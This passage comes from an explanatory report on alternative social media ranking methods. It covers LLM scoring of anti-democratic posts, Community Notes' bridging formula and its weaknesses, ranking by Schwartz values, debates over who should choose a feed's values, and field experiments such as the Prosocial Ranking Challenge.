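- approval of violence for partisan ends
- readiness to vote for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- wanting to keep socially distant from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

Human coders first rated a set of political posts using a manual based on these variables, and they agreed closely with one another (0.895 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then wrote a GPT-4 prompt for each variable to rate how far a post promoted it, and added up the eight ratings. GPT-4's totals put posts in much the same order as the human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 is an identical order. The feed moves posts with high totals further down. In online experiments with prepared feeds, moving high-scoring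 posts down reduced participants' hostility to the other party.

Adding the ratings treats the eight variables as interchangeable, so a post that is mildly objectionable in several ways can tie with one that endorses violence but is otherwise unobjectionable. The score also measures what a text promotes rather than how it affects readers, and some readers of a furious partisan post will come away disliking its author. Which practices count as undemocratic is also politically disputed.

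Classifiers can also look for good qualities. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers for what it calls bridging attributes, such as compassion, curiosity, nuance, reasoning, respect and personal storytelling. Each gives a comment a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to see that quality in the text. A feed can add these scores to its formula just as it adds predicted likes. Because the attributes describe how people write and not which side they are on, a platform can defend them more easily than a list of undemocratic opinions. But they don't measure accuracy, so a courteous, nuanced comment that makes false claims about a vaccine's side effects can still score highly.

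### Finding agreement across camps

Bridging can also work without anyone defining a good post. The software favours items liked by people who usually disagree with each other, using data on who approves of each item rather than its text. The largest system of this kind is X's Community Notes, where volunteers write notes correcting or adding context to posts and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses this method to decide which notes to display, but researchers have proposed using it to rank whole feeds.

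The core of the system is a formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater usually is. The factors are positions on a line. The software infers them from the ratings alone, without labels for left or right, by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

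This example uses invented numbers and ignores some refinements. Every rater in camp A has a factor of +1, every rater in camp B has a factor of −1, and the overall mean plus the rater intercept is 0.3 for everyone.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Plain average | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 raters, all say helpful | 10 raters, all say not helpful | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
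| Bridging note | 50 raters, 80% say helpful | 50 raters, 80% say helpful | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |

The one-sided note's ratings are 0.7 above the baseline in camp A and 0.3 below it in camp B. The intercept has to fit both camps, so it is halfway between these values, at 0.20, and the factor accounts for the rest. Having nine times as many supporters in camp A does not change the intercept. A simple vote would rank the one-sided note higher, but ranking by intercept puts the bridging note well ahead.

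If everyone in camp A rates a note helpful and nobody in camp B rates it, the ratings determine only the sum of the note's intercept and factor, which is 0.7. The fitting procedure uses a penalty on large values to divide this sum between them. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current penalties as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Because the intercept penalty is five times as large, the total penalty is lowest when the factor is five times the intercept. The note's intercept is therefore about 0.12, however many more supporters from camp A rate it.

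A note appears publicly only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several further checks. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note with an intercept of −0.08 or below is labelled "not helpful", and notes in between need more ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour and normally locks a note's status after two weeks. The formula above is only the core of the full system, which also runs variants of the model for particular topics and groups.

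### Where Community Notes falls short

The main complaint about Community Notes is that it publishes too few notes, and publishes them too late. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Meta has reported publishing only 6% under its own version.

He traces much of this to the penalty on intercepts, which in his reading of the code works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero. The bridging note in the example has a true average of 0.5 above the baseline, yet it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A note that everyone called helpful would need 12. Andreou and Sirivianos, whose study appears below, fit the model in a way that makes this penalty much weaker, so the exact figures depend on whose reading of the code is correct. A helpful rating can also lower a note's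 score. If a rater who usually gives 0.7 calls a note helpful, the rating counts as only 0.3 above that person's usual score, which would pull a note at exactly 0.40 below the threshold.

Laprevotte found about 530,000 notes that passed every check in the core model except the intercept, and a third of them had good enough ratings but too few. Waiting often doesn't help, since 44% of the older notes in that group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. He proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight counts, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule added about 36,000 notes, which a cross-section of raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule had published. However, those raters were responding to notes under the existing system, and a looser rule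 would give manipulators more reason to take part.

Another limit is that the core model places raters and notes on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 213 million ratings using two axes instead of one. The first corresponded to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and adding it improved predictions of ratings that were not used to fit the model. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those closest to the middle of the second axis but only 11.7% of those furthest from it.

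This looks like the system failed to detect that left and right agreed, but it might also be working as intended, because these notes did divide people, though not along party lines. Andreou and Sirivianos do not say which interpretation is right. They also found that the notes have low intercepts with one axis or two, so adding a second axis would not be enough to get them published. Somebody has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge, and so far X has done so by default by using a single axis.

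The bridging rule doesn't seem unfair to most small languages, but it needs ratings from both camps, and these languages have too few raters. X publishes 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the Greek figure rises to 11.7% after adjusting for the number of ratings. Only notes in Hindi remain below the global rate after this adjustment.

Bridging also depends on people rating honestly. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) observes that the core model gives every rater equal weight, so careless or hostile ratings count as much as careful ones. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choosing. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note that had already earned "helpful" status,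 and about a day later the note lost it. The reporters can't show that the appeal caused the reversal, since notes change status for other reasons too, but they found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. Suppressing a note takes less effort than getting one published, because an attacker only has to produce disagreement.

Moving from notes to whole feeds brings further difficulties. Note raters judge whether a note is helpful, while someone who likes a post may just be greeting a friend. A feed that required posts to appeal to both political camps would also exclude personal posts, such as a friend's holiday photo. Sparkable, a small non-profit platform, ranks posts by whether people who previously disagreed both rate them highly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also lists Dailymotion, whose 2023 feed added videos with strong or opposing opinions on topics the user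 already liked. But showing people opposing views differs from finding posts that both sides approve of, and people may well respond to it differently.

### Ranking by nineteen values at once

Each of these methods picks out one or two things to promote. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, instead tried to cover the whole range of human values and let users choose among them. They used a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which researchers have tested in many cultures. It has 19 values in four groups:

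- openness to change, such as independence, novelty and pleasure
- self-enhancement, such as achievement, power and wealth
- conservation, such as security, tradition and humility
- self-transcendence, such as caring, equality and tolerance

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so a feed that promotes one value will usually have to give up some of the opposing one.

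GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and scores it from 0 to 6 on every value. Users set a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the post's total is the sum of each score times its weight. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. Its scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while an individual person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07, so GPT-4o did about as well as one more human rater. But both errors are large on a seven-point scale, and the human error is large because people disagree about what values a post expresses.

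This kind of ranking ignores an angry tone, as the two invented posts show. Suppose the political post protests against a cut in disability benefits, and the model gives it 5 for equality and 0 for caring, while the photo gets 5 for caring and 0 for equality. A user with weights of 1 on caring and 0.25 on equality sees the photo first, by 5 to 1.25. If the user swaps the weights, the political post wins by the same margin. Ignoring anger is a flaw for users who mind anger of any kind, but not for those who mind only pointless anger.

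The scale gives a post that contradicts a value the same score, 0, as a post that has nothing to do with it. A user who sets tolerance to 1 will see more tolerant posts, but a bigoted post will rank the same as a recipe unless another value separates them. Neighbouring values also overlap by design, so a user who increases the weights on caring, equality and tolerance may unintentionally give the same quality nearly triple weight.

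The first of two experiments tested whether people could tell when a feed had been re-ranked. The researchers collected posts from the X feeds of 141 Americans and identified each person's strongest values with a 57-item questionnaire. Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly, and were asked which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were right every time for connection to nature, but did no better than chance for respect, meaning not upsetting other people.

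In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and could watch their feed change. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). As people adjusted more values at once, they found the result harder to recognise, although the decline levelled off.

Recognition is a fairly weak test, since a user could correctly identify a feed full of caring posts and still find it cloying. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues treat recognition as a necessary condition, to confirm that the classifier and formula preserve users' choices. They also acknowledge that people may not want to see their own values reflected in a feed. Someone who prizes humility, for example, might not want to read posts about it.

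### What the weight hides

All these methods produce a number that someone multiplies by a weight. The effect of that weight depends on everything else in the formula, so the threshold of 1.875 in the two-post example doesn't measure how much the platform must care about users' time. Under the weights that X published in August 2026, the photo scores 0.20 and the political post 0.425, so with the same predictions the photo would rank first at any "worth your time" weight above about 0.56. A platform could cut that weight by two-thirds and still give the term more influence than before, if the rest of the formula changed too.

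The spread of the predictions matters as much. A model that can barely distinguish good posts from bad ones should keep its estimates close to the average. If it gave the photo 0.54 and the political post 0.46, the threshold would rise from 1.875 to about 9.4, even though the user's opinion of the two posts hadn't changed. Engineers can divide each term by its standard deviation to put the terms on a common scale and make the weights easier to compare, but they still have to decide how many standard deviations of comments one standard deviation of satisfaction is worth.

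Near the threshold, small errors can change the order. At a weight of 2, the photo leads by 1.90 to 1.85. If the model overrates the political post by 0.03, the weight doubles that error to 0.06 and the post is back on top. Raising the weight gives the photo a safer lead in this case, but across thousands of candidates it also lifts the posts the model overrates most, just as ranking by engagement does. A noisy measure of what the feed should optimise may still work better than an accurate measure of engagement, but not at every weight.

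Creators also start to cause these errors deliberately once they know what the feed rewards. In 2019 Facebook found that a substantial share of its most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users in the United States had administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, who reposted copied material that had already done well. Such administrators would adapt to a new formula. A writer can check a draft with a language model and soften it until its compassion score rises, and organised accounts can pretend to disagree so that their later agreement looks like bridging.

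Surveys are somewhat protected from manipulation because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, so creators can't flood them with favourable answers. The model that predicts everyone else's answers is less protected, since creators can imitate the features it relies on. A platform that keeps surveying fresh samples of users can at least detect this, because posts with high predicted scores will start to get worse answers.

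## Who should decide which values a feed serves?

Someone has to decide which values a post expresses, and then how much weight each value gets in the ranking formula. People disagree about the first decision more than one might expect.

### Disagreement starts with the labels

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from real X feeds on Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts after some training and a short test, and the final set covered 5,211 posts, with about six raters for each. For each post, the researchers compared how different people ranked the 19 values. They then compared people's ratings with those of several models.

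| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model personalised to that rater | 0.334 |

This measure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If two people each see one faint value in a post, but not the same one, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet their ratings have a slightly negative correlation. On the rating scale, a person's rating differed from the average of the others' ratings by 1.1 points on average.

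Some of the disagreements are understandable. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed equality, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some saw in the post because they read it as a reminder not to assume too much about strangers. Another post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw loyalty and care in it, while another wrote, "It is about his success." For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict how much of it they saw in posts.

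To build the personalised model, the researchers first ran a pilot study to find 25 questions that captured much of the variation between raters. They then asked all the participants these questions and used the answers to adjust the general model's predictions for each person. The adjustments were largest for humility, caring and dependability, which were also the most disputed values. The personalised model improved only modestly on the general model, but it agreed with a person's ratings better than other people did.

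These labels matter because a feed multiplies them by the weights. Suppose a model gives the disability post 5 for humility. A user who turns humility up will see the post near the top, and if that user sees no humility in it, the control will seem broken. Raising the weight further would only bring up more posts like it. Even if a platform published its weights or put them to a vote, its choice of whose labels to use would still determine much of the ranking. Personalised labels help when people rank their own feeds, but a rule that applies to everyone, such as demoting posts that approve of violence, needs one shared label, so some people's reading has to prevail.

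### The company or the user

The company that runs a feed usually decides which values it serves. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has defended this in court by comparing a platform's curation to a newspaper editor's choice of stories. This is the most practical arrangement, because the company has all the data and can change a ranking weight overnight. But users may have no say. In 2018 Facebook chose to favour contact between friends, and its users had no part in that choice or in the points system that followed. They could leave, but they would lose contact on Facebook with the friends who stayed.

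Company control doesn't always suit chief executives either. In *Towards Platform Democracy*, a 2021 Belfer Center working paper, Aviv Ovadya writes that they often don't want responsibility for divisive decisions, since any choice can bring retaliation from politicians.

Letting each user decide avoids much of this. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube users and found that they watched videos they didn't want recommended in future, including "guilty pleasures" and clickbait. It wants YouTube to give users' feedback more weight. A single rule for everyone also suits some people badly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable stories entirely, while others wanted to see what their relatives were reading so they could talk to them about it.

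Bluesky users can already subscribe to feeds that other people have built, and Mastodon users can join a server whose moderation they like. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) also proposes letting people instruct a feed in plain language, or copy an audited ranking algorithm, alter it and compare the results side by side. But so few people use such controls that whoever sets the default still decides for nearly everyone.

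### When one person's feed affects other people

Even if everyone used the controls, they might produce a result that nobody wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile feed gives its user entertainment worth 2, and that the user then passes on enough bad temper to make each of 100 contacts worse off by 0.03. Each person gains 2 by choosing the hostile feed, whatever the others do. If they all choose it, each also loses 100 × 0.03 = 3 from their contacts' bad temper, and ends up 1 worse off than if nobody had chosen it. Better controls wouldn't help, because everyone has already picked the feed that suits them best.

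There is some evidence that hostility spreads this way. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users, those users' posts became less toxic, which presumably improved other people's feeds a little too. Rumours can also spread from someone who enjoys unreliable stories to friends who had filtered them out. Feeds may also affect norms, since what people see is part of how they learn which insults others will tolerate.

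Nobody has measured the total harm these effects cause, and the argument depends on how large it is. In the example, if each contact loses less than 0.02, everyone is better off with the hostile feed. Ovadya adds that choice could make matters worse, because the people most likely to fall into extremism often seek out communities that reward it.

Much of a feed raises no such problem, because people can decide for themselves whether to see football or cats. For the rest, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can move a value's prevalence in their own feeds from what is usual in other people's. Nobody could then mute tolerance completely, for example, but someone would still have to set the limit.

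### Experts, lotteries and volunteers

Experts are an obvious choice to decide this, because measuring how one person's feed affects others is technical work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, for example, is a set of expert recommendations. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, experts helped choose the rankings. Stray and colleagues held a competition in which 15 academic judges assessed the entries for scientific interest and practicality. The organisers took three rankings from the competition and added two of their own.

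That is a reasonable way to design an experiment with consenting adults. For a permanent feed, someone would also have to decide how much enjoyment people should give up to reduce hostility. A political scientist can estimate how much a ranking reduces hostility, but has no special authority on that trade-off. Ovadya makes a similar point about Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. He thinks its members take the job seriously, but says "it is still an elite body".

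Asking all users directly has gone badly. When Facebook held votes on its policies, hardly anyone took part. Cheng and colleagues propose a daily ballot on temporary priorities, such as more local news, which could easily have the same low turnout.

Ovadya's alternative is to ask a few people and give them time to think. His model is the citizens' assembly, which Ireland used on abortion and France on climate policy. In his example, Facebook pays an independent organisation to run an assembly on political advertising in the United States:

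1. Facebook commits in advance to adopting any proposal that wins over 70% of the vote, or to explaining in detail why it has rejected one that wins over 50%, or both.
2. Users volunteer for a pool, and a lottery picks about 100 of them to match the population.
3. Over one to three weekends, the members hear from experts, politicians, campaigners and the company.
4. They spend at least one more weekend discussing proposals in small groups, and then vote.

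Ovadya estimates that this could take less than three months. The members would be paid for their time and would have little to gain from pleasing the company or a political party. *Overcoming digital threats to democracy* (Khalil, 2024) proposes similar "platform councils", in which ordinary users would sit alongside technology experts. Engineers adjust the formula too often for an assembly to review every change, but it could decide what they should aim for. The first step matters most, because without a commitment the company can ignore the result.

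Meta has tried something similar, without a binding commitment. It brought together more than 250 Facebook users from five countries for three days to discuss misleading content, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that took part in the project. Meta also held a much larger forum on the metaverse, its planned virtual world. In a 2023 essay excerpted by The Living Library, Ovadya called Meta's process a "valuable proof of concept", but he thought it could not be called democratic until participants had more power and the process was more open.

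More than 1,500 people in four countries then took part in a forum on AI chatbots. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes their views as a complement to advice from experts and others. The two forums in November 2025, each with just over 500 people in India and the United States, covered wearable devices and AI agents. Meta says it will periodically report how the forums affect its decisions. None of these forums appears to have set the weights in a feed.

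Tournesol, a Swiss non-profit, relies on volunteers rather than people chosen by lot. Contributors compare two YouTube videos and move a slider to show which one they would recommend more widely. They can also compare the videos on nine optional qualities, such as reliability and clarity. Software turns the comparisons into scores, and a browser extension shows the recommended videos on YouTube's home page.

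An open project like this has to guard against fake accounts. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe trusting people with email addresses from organisations such as universities or the World Health Organization, but not those with Gmail addresses, which anyone can create in bulk. They conceded that this excluded most potential contributors. Under the later rules in *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), trusted users can vouch for others, and everyone else gets a small vote. For each video, the extra voting power for insufficiently trusted users can't exceed two full votes plus a tenth of the trusted total.

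By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, so the average video had appeared in only about 11 comparisons. The Firefox version of the extension has about 1,900 users. People who volunteer to compare videos for an algorithm are also unlikely to resemble YouTube's overall audience.

### The state

Only a democratic government has a mandate from voters, and it can enforce its decisions. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Nikolas Kirby's argument for regulation. He holds that ranking by engagement increases affective polarization, which destroys the trust people need to accept losing an election. The experiments on Meta's platforms and X don't support the claim that engagement ranking increases affective polarization, although they could have missed effects on society as a whole.

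*Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) makes a case for intervention that relies less on polarization. It argues that democratic values can justify some limits on commercialised political influence, even if influencers or platforms lose money. On this view, creators have no right to demand the algorithm that earns them the most.

The European Union has intervened without choosing the values itself. As *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) notes, the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large platforms disclose the parameters of their recommender systems and offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms go much further, requiring companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". Under such rules, a government can classify criticism of itself as negative.

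Elected governments have a milder version of the same problem. Khalil warns that when they regulate mainly under partisan pressure, they disregard the public interest. Constitutions also limit what some governments can require, especially in the United States. Requiring platforms to offer choices is therefore easier to defend than requiring them to promote particular values, but it doesn't solve the problem of everyone choosing a hostile feed.

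### Three posts in three orders

A group needs a rule for combining its members' judgments to decide anything together. In this invented example, 100 users rate how much each of three posts deserves a place in the feed, from 0 to 10. The users fall into camps, and everyone in a camp gives the same ratings.

| Post | Camp A (60 users) | Camp B (40 users) | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
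| Joke about camp B's leader | 7 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Protest against a cut in disability benefits | 3 | 10 | 5.8 | 3 |
| New bus timetable | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Three reasonable rules put three different posts first:

- **Averaging:** protest, timetable, joke
- **Majority rule:** joke, timetable, protest
- **Agreement across groups:** timetable, protest, joke

Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, so camp B's high rating puts the protest first. Under majority rule, strength of feeling doesn't count, and camp A has 60 of the 100 votes in every comparison between two posts. The final ranking is therefore camp A's, which is the exact reverse of the ranking by average. The last rule scores each post by the lower of the two camps' ratings, and the bus timetable comes first because neither camp rates it badly.

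Each rule also has a weakness. If members of camp A exaggerate, giving the joke 10 and the other posts 0, the joke's average rises to 6.0, ahead of the protest at 4.0 and the timetable at 2.0. Exaggeration can't put the joke first under the agreement rule, because camp B still gives it 0, but that rule lets either camp veto any post, including the timetable.

As a compromise, Tournesol gives each video roughly the score that contributors with four-fifths of the voting power meet or exceed in their own ratings, so a video that half the contributors love and half detest gets a low score. In the example, this produces the same ranking as the agreement rule. But if camp B shrank to 15% of users, its objections would no longer count, and the joke would score 7 and rank first.

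A feed has one advantage over an election because it has many places to fill. Cheng and colleagues suggest "population-representative feeds", in which each opinion is as visible as it is common among users. The joke and the protest could then both appear, but a small group with an urgent complaint would still get only a small share of the feed.

### Objections to steering feeds

A common objection is that steering a feed toward particular values is paternalistic, because people should be free to read what they like even if somebody else thinks it is bad for them. This objection has little force when a feed relies on users' own survey answers or settings, because the judgment is theirs. Reducing hostility that spreads to others isn't strictly paternalistic either, any more than a rule against loud music at night is. But participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported slightly worse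 experiences on the platforms, on average, so a platform that reduced hostility by default would be asking users to accept a less pleasant feed partly for other people's benefit. The platform could at least tell users about this tradeoff and let them switch the setting off.

Covert persuasion is a harder problem. Stray and colleagues wanted to change how people felt about their political opponents, and they acknowledge that this raises "serious ethical and political questions". Their participants had agreed to take part in research, but most users of a commercial feed would never know that anyone was trying to change their attitudes. Epstein and colleagues warn that advertisers could use measurements of people's values to tailor appeals to them. They suggest requiring disclosure and letting people opt out.

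How the system pursues its goal also matters. The five rankings in the challenge selected posts for qualities that a person can inspect, such as compassion or reliable sourcing, and the researchers measured attitudes separately. A system trained directly on changes in attitude would promote whatever changed them, including flattering falsehoods about the other party. Selecting for inspectable qualities is much easier to disclose and debate. Engagement ranking can persuade people too, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. That weakens the case for leaving feeds alone, but it doesn't justify persuading people deliberately and in secret.

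Other critics fear that a calmer feed would suppress legitimate conflict. Stray and colleagues agree that conflict is part of democracy. They say they want to move it "from destructive to constructive forms" rather than produce consensus, so they measured hostility, empathy and support for violence instead of agreement on policy. Someone can oppose a benefit cut as strongly as ever without hating the people who voted for it.

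Some of their rankings fit that aim better than others. Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value. A post needed a predicted score of at least 3 out of 5 from each side, and the researchers didn't systematically check the model's scores. The protest against the benefit cut would probably fail this test however politely its author worded it. Another ranking demoted moral outrage along with insults and threats, although outrage may be a reasonable response to losing one's income. Demoting only attacks on people would leave more room for protest, if the software could reliably tell attacks from protest.

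Engagement ranking favours short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty, so keeping it is also a choice. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues make this point in reply to some defenders of engagement ranking, who say that it avoids these difficulties because it is neutral. But showing that it isn't neutral doesn't give anyone else the authority to pick a replacement.

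## What happened when other rankings were tested on real users?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the broadest field test of alternative rankings so far. Psychologists use "prosocial" to describe behaviour meant to benefit other people. Stray and colleagues, who released the results in March 2026, tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election and the inauguration.

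### Five rankings on three platforms

Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page showed them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platform's own order. The control group's posts also went through the server, so slower page loading couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

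- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by their average score on six of Jigsaw's bridging qualities, such as compassion and reasoning. The team left out nuance, because that classifier mostly picked up how long a comment was.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same six qualities and subtracted points for insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar traits.
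- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that cut against expectations about either party, such as a post about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* swapped political and social posts for ones predicted to appeal to both parties, and added more of them if they made up less than 15% of the feed.
- *Add News* removed nothing. It inserted posts from 95 news outlets, chosen for reliability and political balance and matched to the topics in the person's feed, up to 15% of the total.

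The first two rankings moved a post by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50. Jigsaw helped fund those two, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

The six groups contain 9,709 people, with 2,729 in the control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 under each ranking. The paper's main figure of 9,386 includes only those who completed the first survey. Participants answered questions again just before the election and just before the inauguration on 20 January.

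The experiment lasted six months, but participants had a different feed for less time than that before the final survey. The two Jigsaw rankings started on 6 September and the others in early October, except on Facebook, where the others started on 21 October. Participants had therefore used a new ranking for at most about four and a half months when they took the last survey, or at most three months for the non-Jigsaw rankings on Facebook.

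### Slightly less hostility, slightly worse experiences

Across the five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. A person of median polarization who shifted that much would become less polarized than about 51% of people. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties averaged 40 degrees and narrowed by about 1.5, but that result is significant only at the 10% level.

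Participants seem to have warmed slightly to the other party and cooled about as much toward their own, although neither change is statistically significant by itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from participants liking their own party less.

The table gives the results for each ranking. Bold figures are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
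|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as the paper reports them | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

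The estimates are too imprecise to show that two of the rankings work and three don't. Even the gap between the best (0.044) and the worst (0.011) could easily be due to chance. The project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, states that the experiment can't distinguish the rankings from one another. All five estimates point in the same direction, which is encouraging, but less so than five separate successes would be, because every ranking is compared with the same control group. If that group was unusual by chance, all five estimates would be skewed in the same direction.

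The "experience" column comes from questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Answers got worse by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read and that these rankings brought in posts from accounts people had never chosen to follow. According to the announcement, the team also had no chance to test the rankings on users and refine them, as a company would.

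The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than the evidence for the fall in polarization. The team had registered ten main outcomes. If the rankings did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test. The strictest common correction requires each outcome to pass a 0.5% test instead. The decline in experiences passes that test, but the fall in polarization does not. The correction is probably too strict for polarization, which four of the five rankings were designed to reduce, but the evidence for the decline in experiences is still at least as strong.

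The researchers found no significant change in well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. The lack of change in news knowledge is surprising because Add News was supposed to improve it, although a quiz on five headlines is a crude measure. General trust in other people, which the team had registered as a secondary outcome, rose by 0.062 standard deviations.

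The lack of change in support for violence affects how much the thermometer result matters. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between affective polarization and support for violence or undemocratic behaviour. A country could therefore become a few degrees less hostile without its politics becoming safer.

The paper attributes the time changes in the table's last row to all five rankings, but they match its figures for the two Jigsaw rankings combined to within a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X gives an increase of 0.13 minutes a day instead of 0.32. The most likely explanation is that the "pooled" figures mistakenly cover only the two Jigsaw rankings. Diverse Approval, by contrast, reduced time on X by half a minute.

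In their desktop browsers, participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X and between five and six on Facebook, so an extra 0.32 minutes on X is about a tenth of their time there. According to the announcement, nobody knows why the same rankings would increase time spent on X but reduce it on Facebook.

### Turning hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower idea on X, that hostile political posts make people more hostile. Their experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the results in November 2025. A language model checked each political post for the eight anti-democratic variables that Jia and colleagues had turned into prompts, and counted the post as hostile if it expressed at least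 four. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a tenth of what participants saw met that standard.

The team ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. All participants saw their ordinary feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, one experiment moved hostile posts far down treated users' feeds. The other added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to suit the treated users' politics.

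Pushing hostile posts down cut the number people saw by 91%, and these people then rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did. Adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23% and made ratings 2.48 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed during the week, ratings changed by similar or larger amounts. Anger and sadness also rose when people saw more hostile posts and fell when they saw fewer, by roughly four to five points out of 100, but the researchers could no longer detect these emotional effects in the final survey.

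The two experiments support each other well. If hostile posts had no effect, both experiments would produce a significant result in the predicted direction only about once in 1,600 times. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made, so participants are unlikely to have just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

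The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues had planned for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but given how wide their intervals turned out to be, the chance was only a little above 50%. Significant results from experiments with such low power tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

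The study found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts, but this gives a platform only weak reassurance. The repost rate was 0.46% in the group with fewer hostile posts, compared with 0.74% in its control group. The study was too small to show whether this difference was noise or a real drop of more than a third, which would worry product managers.

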